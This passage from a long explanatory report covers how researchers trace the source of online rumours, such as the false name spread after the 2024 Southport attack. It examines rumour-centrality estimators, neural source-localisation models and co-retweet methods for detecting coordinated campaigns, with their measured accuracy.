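However, a post with no retweets is also what one would expect from a careful operator. The consultancy only needs one person with an audience to read its 8:05 post and repeat the claim. If the blogger does so in her own words, the post still has no retweets. A rule based on retweets can't distinguish this post from one that made the same claim by coincidence, so it discards both.

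AI makes this a bigger problem because it lets a campaign plant many small posts with little effort. If each post has a 1% chance of being picked up by a larger account, a single post will probably fail, but 300 posts have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The tool would then show the larger account that picked one up and leave out the planted posts, which together would be the best evidence of a campaign. Finding the first known post wouldn't help much either, because if the blogger had picked up the 137th planted post, the first would be no more "the source" than the other 298 posts the blogger didn't pick up.

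The weight an unseen post deserves depends largely on how easy the claim is to guess. Many people could independently guess that an unidentified attacker is a migrant, but two of them are very unlikely to invent the same full name for him. If strangers post a claim by coincidence only once every four days, the chance of such a post in the hour before the break drops from 63% to about 1%.

### Reporting both posts and looking for contact

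A sensible compromise is to report the first known post and the breaking post separately, then look for signs that the breaking post's author had seen the claim in an earlier post. This means checking every earlier post that makes the claim, even those with few or no retweets.

The best evidence that the post that spread the claim drew on an earlier one is a visible link, such as a quote, a reply or a screenshot. The next best is a shared detail that two people would be unlikely to produce separately, such as a misspelt name, an odd factual error or the same crop of a photograph. Rewording with a language model removes copied phrases, but it can't remove a false name without changing the claim. Evidence of opportunity is weaker still, for instance that the account that spread the claim followed the earlier account or that the earlier account had tagged it. If the only evidence is the order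 of the posts, the report should make that clear.

Some of these checks are cheap. The consultancy's account has 40 followers, so checking whether the blogger is one of them costs 40 cents at X's price of a cent per record. If she follows it and only a few dozen other accounts, that would be fairly strong evidence that she saw the post. If she follows 5,000 accounts, the evidence would be much weaker, because she might have missed it. Finding that she doesn't follow the account would also be weak evidence that she didn't see the post, because she could have found it through a search or received it in a private message.

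By this standard, the link between the troll and the Turkish journalist is a strong lead that needs more checking. In the plane story, the tag shows that the emergency service could have seen the 10:49 post, but nothing yet connects that post to the photograph at 10:53.

### The false name after the Southport attack

On 29 July 2024 an attacker killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, north-west England. A false name for him and false claims that he was a Muslim asylum seeker spread on X within hours, and riots followed. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025) cites an estimate that false or unfounded claims about the attacker had 155 million impressions on X by 9 August.

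Journalists and researchers have since reconstructed much of the claim's route. The table draws on the BBC's *How a deleted LinkedIn post was weaponised and seen by millions*, *From rumours to riots* (2024) by ISD, a research group that studies extremism, and Hyphen's *Overseas X accounts that fuelled 2024 riots still targeting UK Muslims* (2025). Most of these sources give views, not retweets, so it isn't possible to calculate burst scores.

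| Time on 29 July | Post | Reported audience | Known link to an earlier post |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three hours after the attack | A local man writes on LinkedIn that a migrant did it | A few hundred views | He says he was repeating what he had been told |
| Within the next hour | An account on X posts a screenshot of this | Over 130,000 views | The screenshot |
| 16:23 | An online news site shares it on X as "confirmed" | Over 500,000 views | It passes on the LinkedIn post |
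| 16:49 | An X user posts the false name with the screenshot | Not given | The screenshot; the user says the name came from a post that someone has since deleted |
| 17:09 | A party leader reposts this | 500,000 views | The repost |
| After 16:49 | Channel3 Now, a self-described news outlet, publishes the name | Not given | None published |
| 19:25 | End Wokeness, a large political account, posts the name | 2.8 million followers | It cites Channel3 Now |

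The table contains two claims with different histories. The first is that the attacker was a migrant. The first known post in this chain was on LinkedIn, where hardly anyone saw it. The claim became public through screenshots of the post on X, which were viewed more than three million times. TwitterTrails would have started with the screenshots, since it searched only Twitter. Looking for contact between posts leads back to LinkedIn, because the screenshots show where they came from. But the claim was easy to guess, and the BBC describes the LinkedIn post only as one of the earliest pieces of local testimony to use the word "migrant". Other people may well have made the same claim without seeing that post.

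The second claim is the name, which is much too specific to be a coincidence. The 16:49 post also said that the attacker was on an "MI6 watch list". ISD points out that this can't be right, because MI5 handles terrorism inside the UK. Such an error makes copying easier to recognise, and this one appears again in a later post by the man on LinkedIn, who told the BBC that he was just posting what others had been saying online. The name seems to have reached him from people who were already sharing his first post, but without the post times he could easily appear to have started both claims.

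Early coverage featured Channel3 Now prominently. ABC News' *Online misinformation is fueling tensions over the Southport stabbing attack* calls it one of the first outlets to report the name. This is consistent with ISD's finding that an X user had already posted the name, but a reader could easily conclude that Channel3 Now made it up. End Wokeness cited Channel3 Now, so the link between those two is well supported. The false name almost certainly links Channel3 Now to the earlier posts, directly or through others, but the published evidence doesn't show where it got the name.

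ISD judged that the 16:49 post appeared to be the first with the name. If what its author said is right, at least one earlier post included it. That missing post might have been the original or another copy, and it could have had no retweets or hundreds. The 16:49 post is also gone, so a search begun a week later would probably have found neither, and might have identified Channel3 Now, or one of the accounts that cited it, as the first known source.

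Reporting both posts works better here than either simpler rule. Choosing the earliest surviving post would blame whoever hadn't deleted theirs, and choosing the post with the biggest burst would lead to an account that was repeating the name second or third hand. Following the contacts leads back to the 16:49 post and then to a gap, and reporting that gap is more accurate than naming a source. This result relies on the word of the person who posted at 16:49, which nobody can check without the deleted post.

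The police, who had powers that journalists and researchers lack, didn't publicly identify who invented the claim either. They arrested the woman who wrote the 16:49 post, who denied wrongdoing, and released her without charge for lack of evidence (BBC, *No charge over spreading of Southport misinformation*, 2024). Police in another country investigated a man in connection with the false report but dropped the case after finding no evidence that he originated it (Sky News, *Woman arrested after sharing false claims about Southport stabbing suspect*, 2024).

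## Estimating the source from the shape of the network

The search for whoever first posted the false Southport name ended at a deleted post. Source estimators offer another approach when a post is missing. They use the connections between the accounts that shared a rumour to estimate where it began, without using the order of the posts. This could also help when post times are misleading, for example because someone heard a claim at nine and didn't post it until noon.

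### Counting the possible spreading orders

*Rumors in a Network* (Shah and Zaman, 2010) proposed the best-known estimator, rumour centrality. It uses a simple model from epidemiology in which one account starts the rumour, each link passes it on after a random delay, and everyone who receives it keeps it. The delays are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, so if a link has not yet carried the rumour, its chance of doing so in the next minute does not depend on how long ago the sending account received it. An observer who knows the network later sees which accounts have the rumour, but not when they received it.

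Suppose the network is a tree, meaning it has no loops, and every account has *d* links. Suppose also that the rumour is equally likely to spread next along any link from an account that has it to one that doesn't. The source starts with *d* such links, and each account that receives the rumour uses up one and adds *d* − 1 new ones. Once *k* accounts have the rumour, it can spread along *dk* − 2(*k* − 1) links, whichever accounts they are. Every possible spreading order therefore has the same probability, so the most likely source is the account from which the rumour could have spread in the most orders.

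There is a shortcut for counting these orders. *N* accounts can be put in *N*! orders altogether. Take a candidate source *v* as the root of the tree, and let T(*u*) be the size of the subtree that starts at *u*, meaning *u* plus everyone the rumour could reach only through *u*. The rumour must get to *u* before the rest of that subtree, which is true of one in T(*u*) random orderings. These fractions multiply, so the number of possible spreading orders is

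R(*v*) = *N*! / ∏ T(*u*)

where the product covers all *N* accounts, including *v*. The account with the highest R is the rumour centre.

The five accounts form a line, E–A–B–C–D, because the post travelled from A through B and C to D, and E got it directly from A. With B as the root, the subtree sizes are 5 for B, 2 each for A and C, and 1 each for E and D, so R(B) = 120/20 = 6. The raw retweet record of the same post is a star with A in the middle.

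| Candidate | Orders on the true path (line) | Orders on the raw record (star) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 120/120 = 1 | 120/20 = 6 |
| A (the real source) | 120/30 = 4 | 120/5 = 24 |
| B | 120/20 = 6 | 120/20 = 6 |
| C | 120/30 = 4 | 120/20 = 6 |
| D | 120/120 = 1 | 120/20 = 6 |

Given the true path, the estimator wrongly picks B, the account in the middle. It correctly picks A from the raw record, but only because X links every retweet to the original author. For the blogger's post about the buses, with its 6,000 retweets, it would favour her over any one retweeter by 6,000 to 1. On a single cascade, rumour centrality therefore returns only the author already listed on the post.

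To learn anything new, a researcher needs the network of who follows whom and must mark every account that posted the claim in any wording. At X's price of a cent per follower record, the follower lists of 1,000 accounts with 500 followers each would cost $5,000. Even with this data, the model fits X only loosely, because in the model a claim can spread in either direction along a link, whereas a post on X normally travels from an account to its followers.

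The formula also assumes that all accounts have the same number of links. Shah and Zaman show what happens when they don't, using a star of five accounts that have the rumour. The central account has four links, and each of the others has two, one to the centre and one to an account without the rumour. Counting orders makes the centre four times as likely to be the source as any other account, but an exact calculation makes it only twice as likely. The count is wrong because it treats an account with few rumour-carrying neighbours as one that got the rumour late, when it may just have few neighbours. On X, this error would favour people like the radio presenter with 200,000 followers as the suspected source over the consultancy's account with 40.

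Shah and Zaman's correction weights each candidate's count by the probability of one typical order, in which the rumour reaches the nearest accounts first. In their simulations, the correction helped in networks with a few very well-connected hubs, but it produced large errors more often in networks with more evenly spread connections.

A deleted first post remains a problem, because rumour centrality can identify a source only among accounts that visibly have the rumour. Zhan, Ke and colleagues (2026) warn in their review of the field, *Source Detection in Complex Networks*, that this can exclude the true source whenever accounts can stop showing the rumour. Deleting a post has much the same effect as recovery in epidemiology. A researcher can widen the search to accounts without a surviving post, for example by looking for the account whose greatest distance from any known carrier is smallest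 (the Jordan centre). But this works only if the missing account's links are still in the data.

### How often the estimate is right

No branch leading away from the rumour centre contains more than half of the accounts, so the estimator succeeds when the rumour has spread fairly evenly around its source. How often that happens depends on the network.

In a network shaped like a line, the rumour centre is the middle account, so the estimate is right only if the rumour has travelled equally far in both directions. With 100 accounts besides the source, the chance of an even split is about 8%. With 10,000 it is 0.8%, and it approaches zero as the rumour spreads further.

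The source is easier to find in a tree where every account has three links. *Finding Rumor Sources on Random Trees* (Shah and Zaman, 2011) compares the rumour's growth to drawing balls from an urn. One white ball stands for one of the source's three branches, and two black balls stand for the others. Each draw returns the ball with another of the same colour, just as each new account in a branch gives the rumour more ways to grow there. A branch that gets ahead early therefore tends to stay ahead. The chance that the white share ends up above half is 1/4. Only one branch can contain more than half of the accounts, so the chance that any of the three does is 3/4. The remaining 1/4 is the chance that no branch does, in which case the estimate is correct.

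| Network | Chance that the rumour centre is the source, once the rumour is very large |
|---|---|
| Line | 0 |
| Tree with 3 links per account | 25% |
| Tree with 4 links per account | 27% |
| Tree with very many links per account | 31% (1 − ln 2) |
| Tree that grows only polynomially with distance | 100%, if the source has enough branches of similar size |

The 2010 paper had shown only that the chance was above zero and at most 1/2 for trees with more than three links per account. The upper limit holds because the rest of the network looks the same from the first two accounts to have the rumour, so its later spread cannot show which of them had it first.

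Follower networks expand quickly with distance, so the 25% to 31% rows are the closest comparison. Picking the right account out of a million a quarter of the time, with no information about timing, is remarkable, but that accuracy is far too low to justify naming someone in a news story.

When the estimator misses the true source, it usually comes close. Matsuta and Uyematsu (2019), in *On the Distance Between the Rumor Source and Its Optimal Estimate*, calculated that the true source lies within three links of the estimate about 97% of the time when each account has three links, and 98.5% of the time when each has six. This is less useful when many accounts are that close. There are 22 accounts within three links in a tree where each account has three links, and 187 where each has six. If each had 100, there would be almost a million, though only those with the rumour could be the source.

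Real networks have loops, so Shah and Zaman build a tree of shortest paths from each candidate and score that instead. They tested this by simulating rumours on maps of the US power grid and the internet, stopping when 400 nodes had the rumour. On the power grid, the estimate was exactly right 3% of the time, compared with 0.25% for a random guess among the 400. On an artificial "small-world" network, it was exactly right 16% of the time, and most of the wrong estimates were only a few links from the source. Neither real network is a social network, and in every test the rumours spread exactly as the model assumes.

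### Estimators that learn from examples

Newer estimators replace the formula with a neural network, which researchers train on many past or simulated rumours with known sources. The network learns what those sources have in common. The usual type, a graph neural network, starts with a few numbers for each account, such as how many links it has and whether it has the rumour. It repeatedly combines each account's numbers with those of its neighbours, then gives every account a score. Accounts that score above a cut-off are the estimated sources.

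One practical difficulty with this approach is that a model can be trained on the full histories of old rumours, but an investigator in a hurry may have only a snapshot of who has posted so far. *Latent Distribution Modeling for Source Localization under Training-Inference Observation Mismatch* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a model that uses what it learned from complete histories to adjust the numbers it derives from a snapshot.

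They also built a new dataset, Twitter25, from 981 cascades of retweets, replies and quotes about events between January and June 2025, involving about 564,000 users. They used fact-checks from Snopes and PolitiFact to label which events were real. The table gives the model's results on this dataset and three older ones. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), and is 1 for a perfect answer.

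| Dataset | F1, new model | F1, best earlier model | ROC-AUC, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter25 | 0.342 | 0.317 | 0.807 |
| Twitter25 without quotes | 0.380 | 0.360 | 0.818 |
| Twitter15 | 0.314 | 0.307 | 0.781 |
| Twitter16 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.789 |
| Weibo | 0.311 | 0.325 | 0.789 |

Hou and colleagues report an average relative gain in F1 of 3.1% over the best earlier model, across these five tests and eight simulated ones. At an F1 of 0.342, that is a gain of about 0.01. If precision and recall were equal, this score would mean that about a third of the flagged accounts were sources and that the model missed about two thirds of the sources. Flagging every user would score 0.18, because a tenth of the users in each cascade count as sources.

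In this test, the sources of a real cascade are the earliest 10% of its users. A Twitter25 cascade has about 575 users on average, so about 58 count as sources. One of them wrote the post, and the rest reacted quickly. Anyone with the post times could get a perfect score by putting the users in order. The test therefore measures how well a snapshot can replace missing times. That is a fair question, but a high score wouldn't mean that the model could find the first known post of a claim, let alone the operator behind it.

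The shape of the data may also lower the scores. Twitter25 has only about 1.1 links per user. If most retweeters are linked only to the original author, as in X's raw records, early and late retweeters occupy identical positions, and no method that relies on shape can tell them apart. Hou and colleagues' explanation, that real rumours don't follow fixed rules and that users differ in influence and activity, could also be true.

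Scores are higher on simulated rumours, but those are also easier to trace. In the version where nobody recovers, 10% of accounts start the rumour and the simulation stops when 30% have it. Flagging everyone with the rumour would catch every source with a precision of about a third, for an F1 of about 0.5. The new model scores between 0.498 and 0.597 on the four simulated networks, with the highest score on a Facebook network.

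Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Wang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PDSL*, report an F1 of 0.708 on real Twitter cascades, about twice the best score in the table. But their F1 is an average over two classes, sources and non-sources, and non-sources are easy to label correctly because most accounts are non-sources. One of the older models they tested scored 0.473 on the same data by labelling every account a non-source. They also counted the first 20 users of each Twitter cascade as its sources. When Hou and colleagues ran PDSL on their own simulated rumours, it scored between 0.166 and 0.358. The gap is a good reason to distrust any single figure, although a rival team may not have tuned PDSL well.

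### When different sources leave the same evidence

Some of these errors would remain even with a perfect method, because different sources can produce the same evidence. Zhan and colleagues illustrate this with three accounts in a row. The rumour takes one hour to cross each link, and an investigator sees only the time it reaches the middle account. A rumour from either end arrives after one hour, so the source is not identifiable from that observation. It would be identifiable if the investigator could also see which neighbour passed the rumour on.

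Often the observed outbreak is compatible with two candidate sources, even though they would usually leave different traces. Zhan and colleagues argue that the method should then return a ranking, a set of candidates, or a probability for each candidate, because a single name would hide the uncertainty.

The line of five accounts shows why this is better. If all five were equally likely to be the source beforehand, the counts 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 give probabilities of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Naming B alone has a 37.5% chance of being right, while a list of A, B and C has an 87.5% chance of containing the source. In this example, the source is on the list but is not B.

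The effective number of candidates, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), is one measure of the remaining uncertainty, where *p* is each account's probability of being the source. It equals the actual number of candidates when all are equally likely and falls to 1 when one is certain. For the line it is 4.1, so knowing the shape has reduced five suspects to the equivalent of about four.

### Testing the assumptions against a campaign

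Rumour centrality assumes a single source, but a campaign can start a rumour from dozens of accounts at once. Suppose nine accounts form a line and the operator controls the second and the eighth. The rumour spreads from both until all nine have it. The estimator picks the fifth account, a bystander who was among the last to hear the rumour, because a rumour starting there could reach the other accounts in 70 possible orders, compared with 8 for each of the real sources.

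Methods that allow for several sources avoid this mistake, but they face a much larger search. If 20 of 1,000 accounts started a rumour, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20. Zhan and colleagues point out that taking the 20 accounts with the highest individual probabilities doesn't generally give the most probable set. Two neighbouring accounts may each have a high probability because either could explain the same part of the spread, even if it is unlikely that both were sources.

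The number of sources is usually unknown too. NETSLEUTH, one method that Zhan and colleagues describe, looks for the set of sources that gives the shortest description of how the rumour spread. Listing an extra source lengthens the description, so the method adds one only if it shortens the rest by more than that.

In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the estimated sources were on average about one to three links from the true ones, even though each method was given the number of sources. An error of one link can still leave many candidates, since each of the 198 members of the smallest network is linked to 28 others on average. The gain over simpler methods was modest. LPSI, a 2017 method that passes labels between neighbours without training, was at most 0.8 links worse. The simulated sources were chosen at random or nearly so. The operator of a real campaign chooses accounts for a purpose,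 so a model trained on random sources may do worse there.

Recommendation feeds also break the assumption that a rumour spreads only along links in the follower network, because X shows people posts from accounts they don't follow. The retweet record doesn't show who saw a post, so a researcher can't add the missing links. If a feed could show any post to anyone, every account would be linked to every other, all candidates would have the same rumour centrality, and the estimate would be a random guess. Real feeds are more selective, but nobody outside the platforms knows by how much.

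Jumps between platforms cause similar trouble. An estimator that used only data from X could not have traced the migrant claim in Southport to LinkedIn. Some methods handle several connected networks at once. One that Zhan and colleagues describe uses recorded transmission directions to trace a rumour backwards across the networks. It requires data on how the networks connect and, for some accounts, which neighbour passed the rumour on, but screenshots and private chats rarely leave such a record.

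An operator who knows that investigators use the method can also manipulate its result. Suppose the true source has three branches of 100 accounts each, which makes it the rumour centre. The operator then creates 300 fake accounts, links them all to one innocent person at the end of a branch and has them repeat the claim. That person and the fake accounts now make up 301 of the 601 accounts in the network, so the person becomes the rumour centre. Language models make that many accounts much easier to run.

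Campaigns tend to repeat themselves, which helps investigators. Zhan and colleagues explain that several independent outbreaks from the same unknown source can let investigators tell apart candidates that they could not distinguish from a single outbreak, if those candidates would usually leave different traces. If the consultancy pushes ten false claims through the same few dozen accounts, those accounts will keep reappearing while the bystanders vary from one claim to the next. The consultancy could avoid this by using new accounts for every claim, but new accounts have few followers and so reach fewer people.

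## Linking accounts that retweet the same posts

A campaign that reuses its accounts leaves a pattern in the retweet record, even if nobody can find the first post of any of its claims. If the consultancy's few dozen accounts retweet the same posts week after week, a researcher can search for that overlap with a co-retweet network, which links accounts that retweeted the same post. TwitterTrails instead uses a co-retweeted network, which links authors who were retweeted by the same account and is better suited to showing the sides in an argument.

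### Authors who share an audience

TwitterTrails draws the co-retweeted network with the Force Atlas 2 layout algorithm, which treats links as springs, so authors with many retweeters in common end up close together. The Louvain algorithm then sorts the authors into communities by searching for groups whose internal links have more total weight than a random arrangement would produce.

Treating closeness on this map as agreement assumes that people retweet what they agree with. The TwitterTrails team checked this with a user survey, a study of profiles and a review of over 100 research papers. Their *Trails of Propagation* reports that a retweet generally indicates interest, trust and agreement, though less reliably when the retweeter is a journalist.

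For the photograph of the supposed refugee with an ISIS flag, the map showed two camps. One had five accounts, with *The Independent* and its debunking at the centre. The other had six, which promoted the false claim or a "false flag" conspiracy theory. These six included the first account to make the claim and the author of the earlier "false flag" post, which had looked like an accidental match when posts were sorted by time. The grouping is a useful lead, but it rests on few retweets, since *The Independent* received 866 of the 1,203 and the six accounts shared at most the remaining 337.

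The #Pizzagate map showed a single dense group, whose members often used words such as "trump" and "#maga" in their profiles. Metaxas and Finn usually see two camps in political stories, and conclude that this rumour grew in an echo chamber where nobody expressed doubt. Their hashtag search probably contributed to that result, because it missed anyone who dismissed the story without using the hashtag.

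The troll account that had posted in Turkish was near the centre of the group, close to accounts known for spreading Russian propaganda during the election. Their closeness shows that they shared an audience, but it doesn't show that they worked together, because authors don't choose who retweets them. One account that retweets 50 authors creates 1,225 links between them. If the consultancy had 30 fake accounts retweet both its candidate and a respected local doctor, the two would appear close together on the map without the doctor's knowledge.

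### Scoring the overlap between two retweeters

To look for accounts that act together, researchers turn to the retweeters. Pacheco and colleagues demonstrated the usual method on posts about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation that disinformation campaigns targeted during the Syrian civil war:

1. List the posts that each account retweeted, and drop accounts with fewer than ten retweets.
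2. Give each post a weight, which is lower the more accounts retweeted it.
3. Score every pair of accounts by the cosine between their weighted lists.
4. Keep only the links with the highest scores.
5. Treat each set of accounts that is still connected as a possible group.

Without weights, the cosine is the number of posts both accounts retweeted, divided by the square root of the product of the total number each retweeted. Suppose A retweets posts 1, 2, 3 and 4, B retweets posts 1, 2, 3 and 5, and C retweets posts 4, 6 and 7. A and B have three posts in common and score 3/√(4 × 4), or 0.75. A and C have one in common and score 1/√(4 × 3), or about 0.29.

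Giving more weight to posts that fewer accounts retweeted can reverse that order. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses the weight ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts in the data and *n* is the number that retweeted the post. If 500 of 1,000 accounts retweeted each of posts 1 to 3, and only two retweeted each of the others, the popular posts each have a weight of 1.1 and the obscure ones 6.2.

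| Pair | Posts in common | Score without weights | Score with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 2 and 3 (popular) | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| A and C | 4 (obscure) | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The weighted scores make more sense, because it is more surprising for two accounts to retweet one post that nobody else retweeted than three posts that half of all accounts retweeted. Still, A and C's high score depends on one post, which both could have retweeted by coincidence. The minimum of ten retweets in the first step makes such coincidences less common.

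The weighting also makes campaigns harder to detect when they retweet popular posts. If the consultancy's accounts all retweet the blogger's post about the buses, they are among 6,000 accounts that did so, and the overlap adds very little to their scores. The method is much better at catching accounts that promote posts few others retweet.

### Choosing which links to keep

Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5% of links. This left two main groups, one that retweeted posts supporting the White Helmets and one that retweeted posts attacking them. A percentage cut-off always keeps some links, even if the data contain no campaign.

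A fixed cut-off score has the opposite weakness, because it can leave too few links. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues, 2020) studied the 1% of accounts that retweeted most during the campaign. These 10,782 accounts produced 44% of all retweets and form about 58 million possible pairs. A cut-off of 0.9 left only six links between them.

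They chose a "backbone" filter instead, which judges each link against the other links of the same account. For a link that carries a share *p* of the total weight of an account's *k* links, the filter calculates (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1), the chance of a share at least that large if the weight were divided at random. If an account has 20 links, a link with a quarter of the weight gives 0.004 and would pass a cut-off of 0.05, but a link with a twentieth of the weight gives 0.38 and would fail. The filter kept 276,775 links. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, lists at least six studies that combine weighted retweets, a backbone filter and the Louvain algorithm in this way.

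Nizzoli and colleagues then raised the cut-off in small steps and watched how each community shrank. Some lost members steadily, while others stayed nearly whole until the cut-off was very high, which suggests that almost all their members behave alike. They argue that each community has its own typical level of coordination, so a single cut-off for the whole network will miss some communities.

Buying the 11.3 million posts needed to repeat this study would now cost about $56,000, at X's price of half a cent each. The pay-per-use plan's monthly limit would spread the purchase over six months.

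Researchers also disagree about whether an account is more suspicious when it has one near-identical partner or many fairly similar ones. *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections* (2025) treats one very close match as both necessary and sufficient for coordination, and keeps only each account's three nearest neighbours. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* instead ranks accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high for accounts with many links to other well-linked accounts.

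The tests favour the second view, at least for large state-backed operations. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, ranking accounts by centrality instead of filtering by link strength raised precision by 0.42 on average, with similar recall. Silva and colleagues found the same tendency with a different method. Ranking by centrality could easily miss a pair of accounts that only copy each other, but few operators would run a campaign that small.

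A stricter variant of the method counts only very fast retweets. *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer, 2020) linked accounts that had retweeted the same post within ten seconds of its appearance, according to *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021). The version in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* links accounts that repeatedly retweet the same authors quickly, and it worked best with a 60-second limit. Other methods use much longer windows. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) tests one that counts the posts two accounts both retweeted in a seven-day period.

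### Tests on state-backed operations

Measuring accuracy requires accounts whose status is known. Twitter published the posts of accounts that it had removed and attributed to state-backed operations, but it didn't publish ordinary accounts for comparison. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) supplies these for 26 operations that Twitter had attributed to 16 state actors. It includes up to 100 posts from each of 303,000 control accounts, which had used the same hashtag on the same day as an operation's account.

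*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* compared five signals in operations from six countries or pairs of countries, using control accounts chosen in much the same way. The first column of figures in the table shows the share of each operation's accounts that appear in the co-retweet network. The other columns show ROC-AUC scores for ranking accounts by centrality.

| Operation | Accounts in co-retweet network | Co-retweets | Fast retweets | Links | Hashtag sequences | Similar text | All five |
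|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | 94% | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Venezuela | 85% | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Egypt and UAE | 76% | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Iran | 62% | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Russia | 59% | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| China | 58% | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Co-retweets and shared links each average roughly 0.82, followed by similar text at just under 0.8, hashtag sequences at about 0.7 and fast retweets at only 0.61. Co-retweets are the only one of the five signals to score above 0.7 for every operation. However, they can't be used to find accounts that share no retweets with anyone, which made up two in five accounts in the Chinese operation.

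The strict cut-offs common in earlier research do badly on this test. Keeping only the top 0.5% of co-retweet links gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.55, the same score as a filter that flagged a tenth of the campaign's accounts and no organic ones. Keeping the top 20% raised it to 0.69, but the researchers found that setting using the labels, which someone investigating a new campaign wouldn't have.

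The control accounts may also make the task too easy. Seckin and colleagues warn that they have the full history of each operation's accounts but only short extracts from the controls. In the Cuban data, campaign accounts average about 9,500 posts each and control accounts about 45. Accounts with thousands of posts have far more opportunities to overlap, so part of the high score for Cuba could reflect this difference in the amount of data.

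Some coordinated accounts also end up among the controls. If an operation used #crypto, for example, the controls may include spammers who promote a cryptocurrency together. A detector that flags them has correctly found coordination, but the flags count as false positives.

In a newer test, Silva and colleagues applied a method that adjusts for each account's activity to nine of these operations. Their best version, which combines retweets, hashtags and links, had an average ROC-AUC of 0.75. It scored 0.97 for Cuba, so the imbalance in posts probably isn't the whole explanation for that case. It scored 1.0 for one Venezuelan operation but only 0.34 for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing, because it ranked the controls as more suspicious than the campaign.

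Even these scores cover only part of each operation, because Silva and colleagues required at least ten qualifying posts per account and ignored any item that fewer than ten accounts had used. About half of the operations' 9,800 accounts met these requirements, compared with under 4% of the controls. Campaign accounts therefore made up about half of the pool that the method ranked. In a normal collection they would be rare, and precision would be much lower. The ten-account minimum also helps small campaigns avoid detection. If nine of the consultancy's accounts promote a post that nobody else retweets, the filter discards it.

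Training a classifier on known operations improves the scores. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, a classifier trained on the combined network reached a precision of 0.96 on other accounts from the same operations. The improvement may not carry over to new operations. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) trained a classifier on daily coordination networks in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*. Its F1 was 0.98 on later activity by campaigns in its training data, but 0.71 on unfamiliar activity, mainly because it flagged more legitimate users.

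### Eleven groups in the Israel-Hamas war

*Israel-Hamas War on X* applies these methods to accounts that nobody had labelled. The researchers had 4.6 million posts by 1.5 million accounts, nearly all from the ten weeks after the attack of 7 October 2023. They excluded items used by fewer than five accounts, and accounts that had used fewer than five items. They then kept the top 0.001% of links between accounts, a cut-off 500 times stricter than that of Pacheco and colleagues, and examined groups of six or more accounts.

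| Signal | Accounts with enough data | Groups found |
|---|---|---|
| Retweets of the same authors | 159,120 | 8 |
| Same words | 49,339 | 3 |
| Same images | 36,455 | 0 |
| Same hashtags | 6,643 | 0 |
| Same links | 227 | 0 |

Shared links did as well as co-retweets in the tests on state operations, but here hardly any accounts posted enough links to compare. The result depends heavily on how the accounts in a dataset behave.

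The 11 groups contained 541 accounts and had little in common with one another. The largest mostly retweeted accounts associated with Iran's supreme leader. Others retweeted an Indonesian news account, the press office of a Muslim community in Britain, or Islamic greetings from a Pakistani organisation. One group had copied a message from a Quaker lobbying organisation, which had openly asked people to post it.

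To see which groups spread falsehoods, the researchers had GPT 5.2, a language model, review the 191 posts that at least five accounts in one group had retweeted. It marked 12 as misleading, all from three groups, and one of the researchers checked those 12 against fact-checks. The researcher didn't check the 179 posts that the model had cleared, so the true number could be higher. The count covered only retweets, so it left out a fourth group that had copied and pasted one of the same misleading claims.

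This leaves most of the groups with no known connection to false claims. The researchers consider four groups more suggestive of inauthentic activity and another four consistent with open organising, but say they would need more data about the accounts to be sure. One of the four suspicious groups had no misleading posts among those checked.

The researchers also simulated removing accounts. Removing the 30 that had retweeted the misleading posts most often eliminated 37% of those retweets within the groups. When they instead removed the 30 accounts that had retweeted the 191 posts most often overall, every misleading post still had some retweets from the groups. A platform that knew only which accounts were coordinated and most active would have removed mostly people promoting a cause.

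### Telling a campaign from a community

Supporters of the same party, team or cause retweet the same posts without anyone directing them. Nizzoli and colleagues found seven communities in the UK election data. Three supported the Conservatives, Labour and the Scottish National Party respectively, and a fourth promoted tactical voting. The other three were smaller and more tightly coordinated. Two were campaigns by people with a grievance, one about the state pension age for women born in the 1950s and the other about a tax on past earnings. The third consisted of users who attacked Labour, often over antisemitism.

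Among the pension campaigners, the share of accounts that Twitter had suspended fell as coordination rose. Suspension is only a rough sign that an account is fake, but the accounts that behaved most alike in this group seem to have been the most genuine. A journalist who treated similar behavior as evidence of fakery would probably have accused real campaigners.

Better statistics can solve part of the problem, because some similarity comes from activity alone. If two people each pick 500 posts at random from the same 1,000, they will share about 250 and have an unweighted score of 0.5. If they pick ten each, they will usually share none. Silva and colleagues therefore compare each pair with a **null model**, a version of the data in which each account is as active and each post as popular as in the real data, but who shares what is random. The p-value is the proportion of random pairs at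 least as similar as the real one.

In the Cuban data, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, but comparing them with random pairs with the same activity gave very different results. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, so its overlap was unlikely to arise by chance. The busier pair had a p-value above 0.9, meaning that its accounts were less alike than most of the random pairs.

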